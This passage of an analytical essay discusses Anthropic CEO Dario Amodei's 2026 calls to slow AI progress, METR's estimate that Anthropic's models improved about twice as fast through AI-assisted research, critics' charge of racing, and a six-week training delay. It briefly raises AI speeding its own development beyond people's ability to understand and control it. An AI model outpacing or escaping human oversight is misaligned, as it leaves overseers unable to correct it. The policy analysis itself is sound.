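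By September, Amodei was convinced that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wrote that he had come to this view over the previous few months, and he gave two reasons. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

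Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is progressing but doesn't slow it down.

On November 5, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

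The contrast is awkward for Anthropic and shows how much the company would have to change to follow Amodei's advice, but it doesn't quite prove hypocrisy. METR was assessing Anthropic in October, only weeks after the September essay, and much of the work behind those results must have started earlier. Amodei had also said that AI was accelerating, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, so METR's estimate supports his description of the problem.

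Amodei says Anthropic continues to develop AI because stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely; if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop." He also thinks a leading company has more influence over the others. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and calls this "a real tension."

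Critics reply that Anthropic always resolves the tension the same way. Wright pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs the government's permission to slow itself down, and that both had kept training more powerful models. CA23 thinks that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on safety research, but doubts that the lead would last even a month. If the lead is that short, the strategy would defeat its own purpose, because Anthropic would have helped speed up the race and gained almost no time for safety research.

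On November 30 Amodei gave these critics part of what they wanted. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic will delay the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Zarkesh called such steps meaningful sacrifices, but they are small next to the doubling in speed that METR estimates. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year and the delay halted all progress for six weeks, it would still do as much work in 52 weeks as it used to do in 92. To get back to the old pace, it would have to stop for half the year. The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since other research can continue while the training run waits.

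In the same essay, Amodei proposed that governments block the development of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the rule that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, except that it would apply to every company. Amodei's position is consistent if he thinks a pause is worthwhile only when competitors have to pause too. But until such a law passes, Anthropic's leaders would have to choose to stop when they had the strongest commercial reasons not to.
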